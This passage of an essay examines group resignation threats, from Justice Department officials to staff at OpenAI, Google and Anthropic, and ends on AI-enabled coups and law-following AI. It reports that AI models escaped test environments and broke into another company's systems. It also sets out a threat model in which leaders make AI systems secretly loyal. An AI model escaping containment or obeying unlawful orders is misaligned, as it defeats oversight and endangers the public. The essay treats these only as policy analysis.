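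Ingber notes that a rule allowing threats only over illegality would give government lawyers a great deal of power and other professionals almost none. A scientist whose superior tells her to ignore the evidence, for example, may have a serious complaint but be unable to name a law he has broken.

### Whether to stay, and who comes next

After the 2016 election, commentators disagreed about whether decent people should work for Trump, as Clark recounts. Richard Kohn told Republican national security experts that they had to serve if asked. Eliot Cohen, a former State Department official, advised young conservatives to join the administration with a signed but undated resignation letter in their desks, but withdrew the advice five days later. Benjamin Wittes, the editor of Lawfare, thought resigning over a specific illegal order would have more effect than resigning in advance. He also suggested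 that anyone prominent who took a sensitive post should first get a commitment that the department would not have to do anything horrible. Richardson had made a public bargain of this kind with the Senate in 1973. Such a bargain is easier to reconcile with democracy than a private threat made later.

Clark also draws on the philosopher David Luban, who described two roles that an official who stays can take on. A "desk mitigator" uses the position to soften bad policies, while a "desk perpetrator" sets wrongdoing in motion by drafting and signing documents. Luban developed the contrast by studying lawyers who kept government posts in Nazi Germany. He points out that officials can soften policies only if their workplace allows them to push back. Once it no longer does, an official who stays is mostly helping to carry the policies out.

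Erica Newland, an Office of Legal Counsel lawyer, came to regret narrowing Trump's executive actions. Her experience suggests how easily an official can misjudge the effect of softening a policy. The travel ban was failing in court until it was rewritten, and the lawyers' work may be why the later version survived. An official in this position should compare the softened policy with what would happen without her help, which may be very different from what her superior first requested.

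Officials often stay because they fear a worse successor, and this is sometimes a good reason. Bork kept the Justice Department running in 1973, and Cox's staff were able to continue their investigation. But there is nearly always someone worse, so this reasoning can excuse staying through anything. An official who relies on it should be able to name in advance an order that would make her leave. Threatening to resign lets her postpone the choice, because she can object while keeping her post and has to leave only if the threat fails.

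In *Justifying the DOJ Resignations on Principled and Consequentialist Grounds* (2025), the law professor Michael Dorf defends the prosecutors who resigned over the Adams case. He argues that a person whose superiors order a clearly illegal or immoral act should refuse as a matter of integrity, even if she is sure that someone else will do it, with a possible exception for people such as spies working under cover. Susan Hennessey, one of the commentators Clark quotes, had argued in 2016 that staying out of government to satisfy ideals of personal integrity would not make the world safer. Dorf answers that staying in Trump's second administration would not have helped either, because the president had surrounded himself with loyalists who would dismiss anyone who resisted.

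Dorf also thought the resignations did some good by alerting the public and encouraging others to stand firm. He suspected that they had inspired four of New York's deputy mayors to resign a few days later. This is possible, but the deputy mayors cited their oaths and the "extraordinary events" of recent weeks, which could equally refer to the alleged bargain itself. Dorf's argument from integrity is stronger because it does not depend on guesses about the resignations' effects. It justifies an official's decision to leave, but it does not show that she should press colleagues to leave with her, since their consciences may allow them to stay.

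### Clear and disputed cases

According to *The Discipline of Refusal* (Shulkitas 2026), military doctrine requires officers to refuse manifestly unlawful orders but has no comparable rule for harder cases. Writers on both sides of the resignation debate also offer no such rule. The table applies their arguments to senior civilian officials, which extends several of them beyond the situations the writers had in mind.

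| View | Clearly illegal order | Order of disputed legality |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong unitary executive theory** | Advise against it, then leave. The most extreme version would require obedience | The president's reading of the law settles the matter, so officials comply or leave without bargaining |
| **Feaver and Kohn** | Refuse or resign | Advise candidly, then obey, with no threat |
| **Snider and Dubik** | Refuse or resign | Resign quietly in rare cases, but make no threat meant to coerce |
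| **Ingber** | Refuse, since the law may require it, so a group threat is acceptable | Argue and take the dispute to higher officials, with a threat only if the legal case is strong |
| **Luban** | Leave, unless staying gives real room to reduce the harm | Stay while there is room to push back |
| **Dorf** | Refuse and resign, even if someone else will carry out the order | Leave if convinced that the order is seriously wrong |

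The views mostly agree on clear cases. If officials may refuse an illegal order, it is hard to see why they should not be allowed to warn the president first that they will all resign over it. The disagreement is about disputed cases, where the officials could be wrong about the law.

Whether a threat is justified depends a great deal on what the officials ask for. Rasmussen and Kwan (2026), in *Who Checks the President?*, argue that checking contentious policies is the job of elected officials, constitutional institutions and the public, not the military. Ingber, who is much more sympathetic to resistance inside the government, agrees that it cannot replace Congress and the courts. Officials who threaten to resign unless the president adopts their own policy are taking over a decision that belongs to him. They are much easier to defend if they ask him only to stop until a court or Congress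 has considered the question, because someone with the authority to decide can still overrule them. The officials of 2004 came fairly close to this. They wanted the disputed surveillance to stop until it had a legal basis, and within four months a judge had allowed much of it to resume.

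## What AI company staff have achieved by collective pressure

In November 2023 nearly all the staff of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, threatened to leave unless its board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman, the chief executive it had just dismissed. Altman was back two days later. This is the AI industry's closest parallel to the group threats that Justice Department officials made in 2004 and 2021 to restrain an executive, but it restored one to his job.

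Staff at AI companies have also pressed their employers over military contracts and AI safety, mostly through open letters. A few have resigned, but no comparable group is known to have threatened to leave over either issue.

### How OpenAI's staff brought Altman back

A nonprofit controlled OpenAI in 2023, and its directors were supposed to put the company's mission of benefiting humanity ahead of investors' returns. On Friday, November 17, they voted 4–0 to dismiss Sam Altman, the chief executive. They relied partly on a report in which one of the four, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying," according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), which covered Sutskever's later testimony in a lawsuit against the company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, left with Altman.

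Microsoft was OpenAI's biggest investor. By Saturday its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers drawing up papers for a new company to employ Altman's team, as Luciano-Adams (2026) reported in *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*. Investors pressed the board to take Altman back, but on Sunday it appointed a different chief executive. Microsoft then announced that it was hiring Altman and Brockman and offered jobs to anyone who wanted to follow them.

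The staff letter began circulating on Monday, and by the end of the day 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed it, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). The Associated Press could not confirm that every signature came from an employee (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2023), but even a few dozen false ones would have left an overwhelming majority.

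The signers told the directors that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which had assured them it had jobs for everyone, according to ABC13. Sutskever signed too, three days after the vote to dismiss Altman. On November 22, Altman got his job back. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him resigned, Courthouse News reported in *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

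An official who resigns in protest usually has no other job lined up, but OpenAI's staff could have moved to Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world, and kept the same boss and colleagues. Helen Toner, one of the directors who resigned, testified in 2026 that Microsoft's involvement "significantly increased the credibility" of the threat. Nadella testified that he had made the offer because he expected employees to leave en masse. Both accounts can be true, since his offer was a response to a likely exodus but also made it easier for staff to leave.

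The staff also had money at stake. OpenAI was about to let employees sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, and the sale was due to close as soon as the following month. *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* (Clark, Holmes and Victor) reported that by Saturday three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. Fortune (2023) judged the deal "as good as dead" without Altman. Employees therefore stood to lose a lot of money whether they moved to Microsoft or stayed at OpenAI without him. The sale went ahead after he returned.

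The staff may have signed for reasons other than money. The board had not clearly explained the dismissal, and Noam Brown, a research scientist who signed, wrote that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern." Toner later said that many employees had feared retaliation if they did not support Altman. But their finances, loyalties and fears all gave them reasons to sign, so the letter is weak evidence of what they would do for a principle that went against their interests.

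The OpenAI staff's letter threatening to resign is much better evidence that a mass threat can work than the government cases, where most of the testimony that a threat mattered comes from the people who made it. Two of the directors who received the letter have testified. Toner said that Microsoft's offer to hire everyone "changed the calculus" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission. Sutskever said he reversed himself because he feared that the instability would destroy OpenAI, and called the decision "a Hail Mary." The board had also held out against investors all weekend, then gave way within two days of the letter. Investors kept pressing during those two days, but the prospect of losing the staff probably decided the outcome.

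The directors' job was to restrain Altman, so the threat weakened a check on an executive. Nadella vetoed some candidates for the new board and approved others. Altman made some concessions. He agreed to an investigation, and he and Brockman did not immediately get their board seats back. In March 2024 the investigators found that his conduct "did not mandate removal," and he rejoined the board. Sutskever left that May, and shortly afterwards OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team, which had been researching how to control extremely powerful AI.

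### Google and Project Maven

In 2018, Google employees showed that staff could get a company to give up a government contract. Google had won work in September 2017 on Project Maven, a Pentagon program that used AI to help analysts identify objects in drone footage. The Intercept and the technology site Gizmodo revealed the contract in March 2018, and The Intercept (2018) reported that Google had worked through another contractor to conceal its role.

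Fortune (2018) reported that employees petitioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the project and adopt a policy that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than 4,000 people eventually signed. About a dozen resigned in protest, some over the ethics of the work and some because they thought executives had been secretive or had not listened. Nobody is known to have organized a joint threat to leave.

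On June 1 Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told her staff that the company would not renew the Maven contract. The Intercept found that Google had expected the contract to grow to $250 million a year, though executives had played it down as a $9 million deal.

The petitioners did not get everything they asked for. Google kept working on Maven until the contract ran out in March 2019. *Google petition threatens Pentagon cloud contracts* (Bloomberg News, 2018) quotes an email to the signers, according to which Greene said that Google would not pursue similar Defense Department contracts. But people who knew about the decision told The Intercept that Google had not ruled out other military contracts involving AI. For several years, Google's AI policy prohibited applications "likely to cause harm." The company dropped that section in early 2025, according to Lovely's *AI Worker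 Power is Near Its Peak*, a commentary that urges AI workers to organize.

The Pentagon found other companies to do the work. The data company Palantir stepped in shortly after Google left and is still Maven's main contractor, according to the research institute CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* Nolan (2026), in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, names Amazon and Microsoft instead. All three may have taken part, because Maven covers several kinds of work. By May 2025 the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract had passed $1 billion. In the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, the military used Maven's main software to help strike more than 1,000 targets.

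Google's staff changed what Google did for several years but did not stop the Pentagon from using AI to find targets. That was a success for employees who mainly wanted no part in the work, but much less of one for those who hoped to prevent it altogether.

### Anthropic's refusal and the government's response

The Maven software that Palantir built came to rely on Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. Among the companies that train the most capable AI models, Anthropic was the first to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks. In early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon were renegotiating a contract from July 2025. Anthropic refused the Pentagon's requests to allow "any lawful use" of Claude and to remove terms that restricted mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons.

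The word "lawful" offered less protection than it might seem to. In a leaked memo that Lovely quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained to employees that the government can legally buy commercial data about Americans, including their movements, and could use AI to build profiles of them on a huge scale. Near the end of the talks, he wrote, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted one phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data," which covered what worried Anthropic most.

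The Pentagon responded by labeling Anthropic a "supply chain risk," which requires Pentagon contractors to remove Claude from products they use in Pentagon work. The government had previously applied the label only to foreign companies. Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Claude within six months. OpenAI signed its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the talks collapsing.

The Pentagon used two different rules to blacklist Anthropic, so Anthropic filed two lawsuits. In August a judge in California found that one of the supply chain risk designations was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The majority thought the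 Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to prevent it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorized. The ruling let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

Anthropic's leaders made this decision, and no threat by its staff is known to have influenced them. The company's refusal resembled that of an official who declines an order and is replaced by a successor who complies, in this case OpenAI. It caused the Pentagon some inconvenience. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, acknowledged that the department had depended on a single AI vendor and could not easily switch to another on classified systems. He said this would never happen again, and OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to supply classified networks.

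### Letters to employers and a brief to the court

Employees at rival companies supported Anthropic. By March, nearly 900 people at Google and OpenAI had signed an open letter asking their leaders to refuse the same two uses, domestic mass surveillance and autonomous killing. Lovely later put the number at more than 1,000, most of them at Google. The signers did not threaten to leave, and their letter did not stop either company from making a deal with the Pentagon.

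More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit. They argued that punishing a leading American AI company would damage the country's competitiveness. Although they signed in a personal capacity, it took some courage to oppose a government that might soon be their employer's customer. The courts have ruled in opposite directions, so it is hard to credit the brief with much influence on the outcome.

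At least one person resigned over the Pentagon deal, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's work on hardware and robotics, but the deal went ahead. She said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorization "deserved more deliberation than they got."

More than 600 Google employees then signed a separate letter asking Pichai not to make the company's AI available for any classified work. Google still signed a classified agreement that allows "any lawful use," the wording Anthropic had rejected.

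Staff letters accomplished less in 2026 than in 2018. The 2018 petition against Maven had several times as many signers as either of the 2026 Google letters, and Google mostly avoided military work at the time. By 2026 its main competitors were signing Pentagon deals, and the administration had just punished a company that refused. Google had also become less tolerant of employee protest. In 2024 it fired about 50 employees who had protested against a contract with the Israeli government, so the 2026 signers had more reason to worry about their jobs.

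### The DeepMind union and its "research strikes"

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's employees in Britain became the first staff of a frontier AI developer to vote to unionize, according to Lovely, who cites The Guardian. Reports that Google was close to a deal with the Pentagon particularly motivated one worker. Others objected to the company's work for the Israeli military.

The employees wanted Google to promise not to develop technology "whose primary purpose is to cause harm or injury to people." They also asked for an independent ethics body and the right for each employee to refuse a project on moral grounds. If Google did not agree, they were considering protests and "research strikes," in which they would stop doing work likely to improve major products such as Gemini, Google's AI assistant, but continue making minor updates so that managers would not notice.

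A research strike would cost employees less than resigning, because they would keep their salaries. But a secret strike would be a weaker threat, since Google would have no reason to make concessions over a slowdown it did not know about. It would be more like Gary Cohn taking the trade letter off Trump's desk than like a threat to resign. Announcing the strike would give workers more leverage but also make it easier for managers to identify and punish them.

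DeepMind's staff have some reason to want more than promises. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders got it to promise that no military would ever use DeepMind's technology. Google also agreed that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work. The board met only once, in 2015. According to Lovely, the founders tried to break away from Google in 2017, but they stayed after Google raised pay and stock awards for them and their staff. A president can't raise his attorney general's pay to keep him, because the salary is fixed by law.

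The vote did not itself commit Google to any of the demands, and the company is not known to have accepted them.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

Other staff have campaigned about the risk that AI systems themselves will become dangerous. A group of 1,224 employees of frontier AI developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" on July 28, 2026. They warned that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, and that progress could then outpace people's ability to understand or control the results.

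More than 1,200 AI workers signed a statement asking the U.S. government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. Each company faces pressure not to slow down alone, so the signers wanted a way for all of them to slow down together if necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the statement came days after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

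Staff and management were mostly on the same side. Amodei signed the statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Meta's, Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. Staff who could have threatened to withhold their work asked Washington for help alongside their bosses, and nobody threatened to leave.

A count reproduced by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, compares the signatures with the number of employees listed on LinkedIn.

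| Company | Share of staff who signed | Signers | Staff on LinkedIn (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9.8% | 546 | about 5,600 |
| OpenAI | 3.3% | 350 | about 10,500 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.9% | 199 | about 10,200 |

These shares are much smaller than the 97 percent of OpenAI staff who signed the 2023 letter backing Altman, although OpenAI was a far smaller company then and the organizers of the 2026 statement seem to have focused on senior staff. Signing in 2026 was also a smaller commitment, because the statement did not mention resigning.

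Supporters and critics disagreed about the statement's cautious wording. thezvi, who supports the statement, thinks it attracted so many prominent names because it separated preparing for a slowdown from starting one and did not spell out how bad the risks might be. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could kill everyone, called it "softpedaling." He compared the signers to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and open their joint statement by promising better commutes. Soares is probably right that the wording understates what many signers fear. But a blunter statement might have lost the companies' endorsement, which was one of the few things this one clearly achieved.

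The signers' other achievements are harder to establish. By September OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some of their work, and Nolan attributed this partly to the concerns behind the statement. The more obvious cause is that models from both companies had broken into outside systems during tests, and the companies were investigating these break-ins. OpenAI also told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

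### A resignation at Anthropic and three dismissals at OpenAI

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in early September. He wrote on social media that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives." He thought that OpenAI's staff had not fully grasped the stakes, and that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but had convinced themselves they had to win the race because nobody else would be as responsible.

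*Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the researcher's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He urged other researchers to consider whether to keep their heads down or "take this moment to call for different conditions." This was not a call to resign with him, and he did not say which conditions would have persuaded him to stay.

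Two senior colleagues backed him publicly without leaving. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another research team there, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026).

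Coxon got a lot of attention and gave Hubinger and Marks an occasion to say things in public that companies seldom advertise. There is no sign that his resignation changed Anthropic's plans. He announced his departure without first making a demand, so Anthropic could not have kept him by meeting one.

On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust." The company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three disputed this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety, the Associated Press reported. Korbak said talking to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, was part of his job, and that he was told the problem was how he had communicated with it. The three also wrote that they feared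 the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. OpenAI said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute without seeing the messages and the policies. Both sides may be partly right, since a researcher can break a confidentiality rule while trying to warn an evaluator about a real problem. The researchers are not known to have threatened to resign, so their case differs from Coxon's. The dismissals could still affect a future group threat, because colleagues who believe the researchers' account may be more willing to leave but also more afraid to discuss leaving with one another at work.

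### No known pledge to resign together

| Action | Form | Did anyone threaten to leave? | Demand | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Google staff, 2018** | Petition, about a dozen resignations | No known joint threat | Cancel Maven and never build warfare technology | Google did not renew, and others took over the work |
| **OpenAI staff, 2023** | Group threat to resign | Yes, nearly everyone | Replace the board and reinstate Altman | Altman returned and three directors left |
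| **Anthropic, 2026** | Company's refusal | No | Keep limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic and turned to its rivals |
| **Google and OpenAI staff, 2026** | Open letter | No, but Kalinowski resigned separately | Refuse the same two uses | Both companies made Pentagon deals |
| **Google and OpenAI staff, 2026** | Court brief | No | Overturn Anthropic's designation | Courts ruled both ways |
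| **Google staff, 2026** | Open letter | No | Refuse classified work | Google signed a classified deal |
| **DeepMind staff in Britain, 2026** | Union vote, possible research strikes | No | Limits on harmful technology, ethics body, right to refuse | No known concession |
| **Staff of several companies, 2026** | "Pacing the Frontier" statement | No | U.S. support for tools to pace AI | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it |
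| **Coxon, 2026** | Protest resignation | No, he left without a prior threat | Nothing specific | Wide publicity and support from two colleagues |
| **OpenAI safety researchers, 2026** | Dismissals by the company | Not as far as is known | Disputed | They lost their jobs |

AI company staff do not seem to have publicly pledged to resign together over safety or over how a government uses their work. The 2023 OpenAI letter comes closest in form, but its signers wrote only that they "may" resign, and they were arguing about who should run the company.

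A private pledge could still exist without being publicly known, because AI researchers have reasons to keep quiet, including confidentiality agreements and the risk of dismissal. A threat that worked in private may also never have become public, as in government.

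## Whether coordinated resignation could work at AI companies

No AI staff are known to have jointly threatened to resign over safety or a government's use of their work, so there is no track record to show how often such a threat would succeed. It is still possible to work out what the other side would lose, which depends on whether the staff want to restrain the government or their own employer, and on whether those leaving would be executives or technical staff.

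### Officials, executives and technical staff

A president can dismiss his attorney general but not the head of a private company. An executive can therefore refuse an improper government demand and keep her job, as Anthropic's leaders did in 2026, and she keeps control of the company's models. If she resigns, that control passes to someone who may be more willing to comply. So executives have reason to threaten resignation mainly when their board or a controlling shareholder has decided to accept the demand.

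Technical staff cannot refuse the government on the company's behalf. Their threat to resign can influence the government only if their employer decides that losing them would be worse than angering the government. The officials of 2004 and 2021 had a simpler task, because the president was both their superior and the person they wanted to restrain. AI staff are in a similar position only when they want to change what their own leaders are doing, such as training a model the staff consider too dangerous.

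| | Justice Department leaders | AI executives | AI technical staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who can dismiss them** | The president | The board or the chief executive | Their managers |
| **What they can refuse while in post** | A signature or a legal opinion | A contract, or access to the models | Their own work |
| **What the other side loses if they leave** | Legal cover, experience, credibility | Leadership and investors' confidence | Skills and unwritten knowledge |
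| **What they give up** | A public career | Influence over the company, unvested shares | Unvested shares, though rivals may offer more |
| **Duty they can cite** | An oath to the Constitution | A duty not to make the company break the law | Only the laws that bind everyone |

### What the government still needs

Resignations would hurt a government most if it wanted something that did not exist yet, such as a model retrained to stop refusing certain requests. Google's classified agreement with the Pentagon may involve work of this kind. The researcher Alex Turner left over that agreement and explained his reasons in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). In an online discussion of the essay, he apparently added that the agreement gives Google no veto over how the military uses its AI and commits the company to adapting its safety systems to military needs. If so, some Google engineers must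 do that work, and a joint refusal by the few teams able to do it could matter more than a petition with thousands of names.

The number of people an AI company needs depends heavily on the task. Training a new frontier model takes a large organization many months, whereas a much smaller team can retrain an existing one. A walkout by half the staff could seriously delay a new model but still leave plenty of people to retrain an old one.

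If the government only wants to keep using a model that is already running, resignations have very little effect at first, because the remaining operations staff can keep the servers running. Over some months the company might fall behind on security fixes and improvements, but that also gives the government time to find another supplier. Executives have far more power than researchers because they may be able to cut off access, though only while they are in their posts.

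Staff would have the least leverage if the government already held the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and let whoever has them run it. The government could then run the model on its own computers and hire contractors to retrain it, so staff could withhold only future improvements. A model good enough to build profiles of citizens this year will still be good enough next year, even if newer models are better. Resignations at that stage would mainly warn the public.

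Staff who want to limit what a government does with their work therefore need to threaten to resign before the company signs the contract, and certainly before it hands over the model's weights.

### Why a threat might work

AI companies pay their best researchers enormous sums because few people can do the work. Lovely thinks that without legislation, their labor is one of the main things that can shape what the industry does. Rival companies are eager to hire them, and California, where several frontier AI developers are based, refuses to enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Many AI researchers would therefore probably lose little if a threat to resign failed, and the size of that loss was the most important factor in the example of the seven officials.

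Turner tried to use this kind of leverage. He thought Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, might listen if a few people who were hard to replace were ready to leave over the company's government contracts. He first hoped to find about ten engineers, then thought he might need only Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, whose departure he believed would be a disaster for the company. Turner had lunch with Dean and took his case to senior managers, but Google signed the agreement, and Turner left.

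Dean also left, by early August. Turner writes that Pichai tried to keep him, and that no public information connects Dean's departure to the Pentagon deal. Google lost both men and kept its contract. This is weak evidence against group threats, because nobody is known to have told Pichai beforehand that several people would leave if he signed. His effort to keep Dean suggests he would have taken such a warning seriously.

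Resignations also attract attention. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, resigned from DeepMind in October 2026 over its current military contracts. *‘Nice face of the devil’* (Breese, 2026) credits her resignation with making Google reverse its policy of silencing former staff. If that is right, one person's departure changed how the company treats its employees, but there is no sign that it affected the contracts.

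Researchers' ability to move between companies strengthens a resignation threat against their employer much more than one against the government. When a researcher leaves for a competitor, her old employer loses her skills to a rival, but the government can buy from that rival.

### Why it might fail

Google was one of seven companies that agreed to let the Pentagon put their technology to "any lawful use" in classified work. Lovely lists the others as SpaceX, OpenAI, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. They do not all supply the same thing, but if staff at one AI developer walked out, the Pentagon could still turn to others. The walkout would hurt that developer most, and its leaders could fairly say that giving in would lose them the contract without changing what the military did.

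Compliant successors would be easy to find for some jobs. A company with thousands of technical staff can promote deputies or move people from other teams, and someone who disagrees with the objectors may welcome the promotion. Staff may also have strong financial reasons to stay, because much of their pay comes as shares that they receive over several years, and they lose any they have not yet received when they resign.

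Confidentiality terms make it harder to organize a threat or explain one afterwards. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements required departing employees to promise not to criticize the company or risk losing their vested shares. DeepMind employees have objected to lifelong restrictions on criticism in their contracts. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026) reports that Google changed the terms for new hires and says it does not enforce the old ones against former employees, but that researchers want the old contracts amended too. *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced* (Wilkins, 2026) describes growing frustration in DeepMind's London office over the clauses. Even an unenforced clause can deter employees, since they cannot be sure the company will never enforce it.

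The government might also compel the company. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept and prioritize orders for national defense. It is unclear whether he could use it to make a developer retrain a model. But the act's priority power does not cover employment contracts, and the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans involuntary servitude, prevents the government from simply ordering an engineer to stay in her job. If a court forced the company to comply, its staff could still leave, so resignation would matter more then than in most other cases.

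A further problem is that the staff most likely to leave are safety researchers, who tend to worry most about the technology. If they resign alone, their employer loses the people best able to notice a dangerous model, while its products continue much as before. Cameron and de Figueiredo predict this same loss of moderates in government agencies, but it could do more harm at an AI company. If the engineers who build and run the products joined the threat, the company would find the resignations harder to accept and would be less likely to be left with only its least cautious staff.

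### When AI can do the work

Coordinated resignation can work only if a company needs its employees. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that leaders may eventually stop needing most of the people who work for them. Even dictators depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. Once AI systems can do those jobs as well as people, a leader could replace the people with systems built to obey him, and strikes would lose their force. In one of their scenarios, a president installs obedient AI systems throughout the executive branch, and a wave of resignations by officials does not stop him.

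AI companies could lose this check sooner than governments, because their researchers are building systems that can do research. If executives replaced those researchers with these systems, only a handful of people might have access to the most powerful models. Those people could then direct the systems to make later models secretly loyal to them, and no employee would be left to notice or resign.

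In the AXRP interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explained why a few people's refusals can matter so much today. Citing Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power*, he said that soldiers in a coup mostly want to end up on the winning side. The plotters may gather the commanders, announce that everyone has agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects. On the conference call of January 2021, by contrast, each division head learned that his colleagues would refuse. Copies of a single AI system would not need such persuading, because if one copy would obey, the others probably would too.

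Davidson and his coauthors were writing about systems far more capable than those of early 2025. The best evidence of AI companies' progress since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR's researchers spent 11 weeks on the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI.

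Both numbers are uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence it found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50 percent, arguing that Anthropic would also have expanded the computing power it uses for experiments.

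More importantly, neither figure measures how much of the research AI does. If Anthropic's research pace doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounted for 80 percent of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2. That drop estimates what Anthropic would lose without its AI systems, but the strength of a group threat to resign depends on what it would lose without its staff.

Tadepalli's article models software progress as proportional to research labor to the power 0.55, multiplied by computing power to the power 0.45. If half the labor disappears and computing power stays the same, progress continues at 0.5^0.55, or 68 percent, of its earlier pace. But how much labor disappears when people resign depends on how they work with AI. The table compares a company where AI only makes researchers more productive with one where AI does half the research without them.

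| Share of researchers who resign | Remaining pace if AI only makes researchers more productive | Remaining pace if AI does half the research alone |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94% | 97% |
| 50% | 68% | 85% |
| 100% | 0% | 68% |

The calculation treats all researchers as equally valuable, which understates the harm that a few key departures could do. It also leaves out the company's ability to hire replacements or run more copies of its AI. Still, it shows that a large speed-up from AI does not by itself reduce the staff's leverage. In the middle column, when a researcher leaves, the company loses both her own work and the extra work that AI let her do.

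The middle column is probably closer to the truth for now. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it did in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents alone more than doubled what each researcher there could accomplish, although some of his colleagues disagree. But people were still choosing and directing much of the work.

This could change quickly. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI has doubled the pace of progress. In early November the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra (2026) argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company had already crossed it. Staff who intend to use their leverage should probably not count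 on having it for many more years.

### AI systems that refuse illegal orders

If AI replaces the people who might refuse an order, developers could build AI systems that refuse illegal orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents, meaning systems that can do anything an expert can do at a computer, should serve their users loyally but only within the law. It contrasts law-following agents with "AI henchmen," which break the law whenever that would help their user and they expect to get away with it.

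In one of O'Keefe and colleagues' scenarios, set in 2032, a president who is losing an election secretly orders a team of military AI agents to kill her opponent, and they hack his self-driving campaign bus and steer it off a bridge. Human officers given the same order might refuse, partly because they could go to prison for obeying, but that threat doesn't deter an AI system. O'Keefe and colleagues therefore want the law to impose duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights, and to require anyone who deploys one in government to show first that it obeys the law. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) adds that an agent should obey the law even when someone instructs it not to.

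They acknowledge serious obstacles. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that an AI system will follow any particular set of rules. Some people would also pay for agents without legal limits, because each limit makes an agent less useful to someone who wants to break the law. It is also unsettled which laws an agent should follow and how much legal risk it should take.

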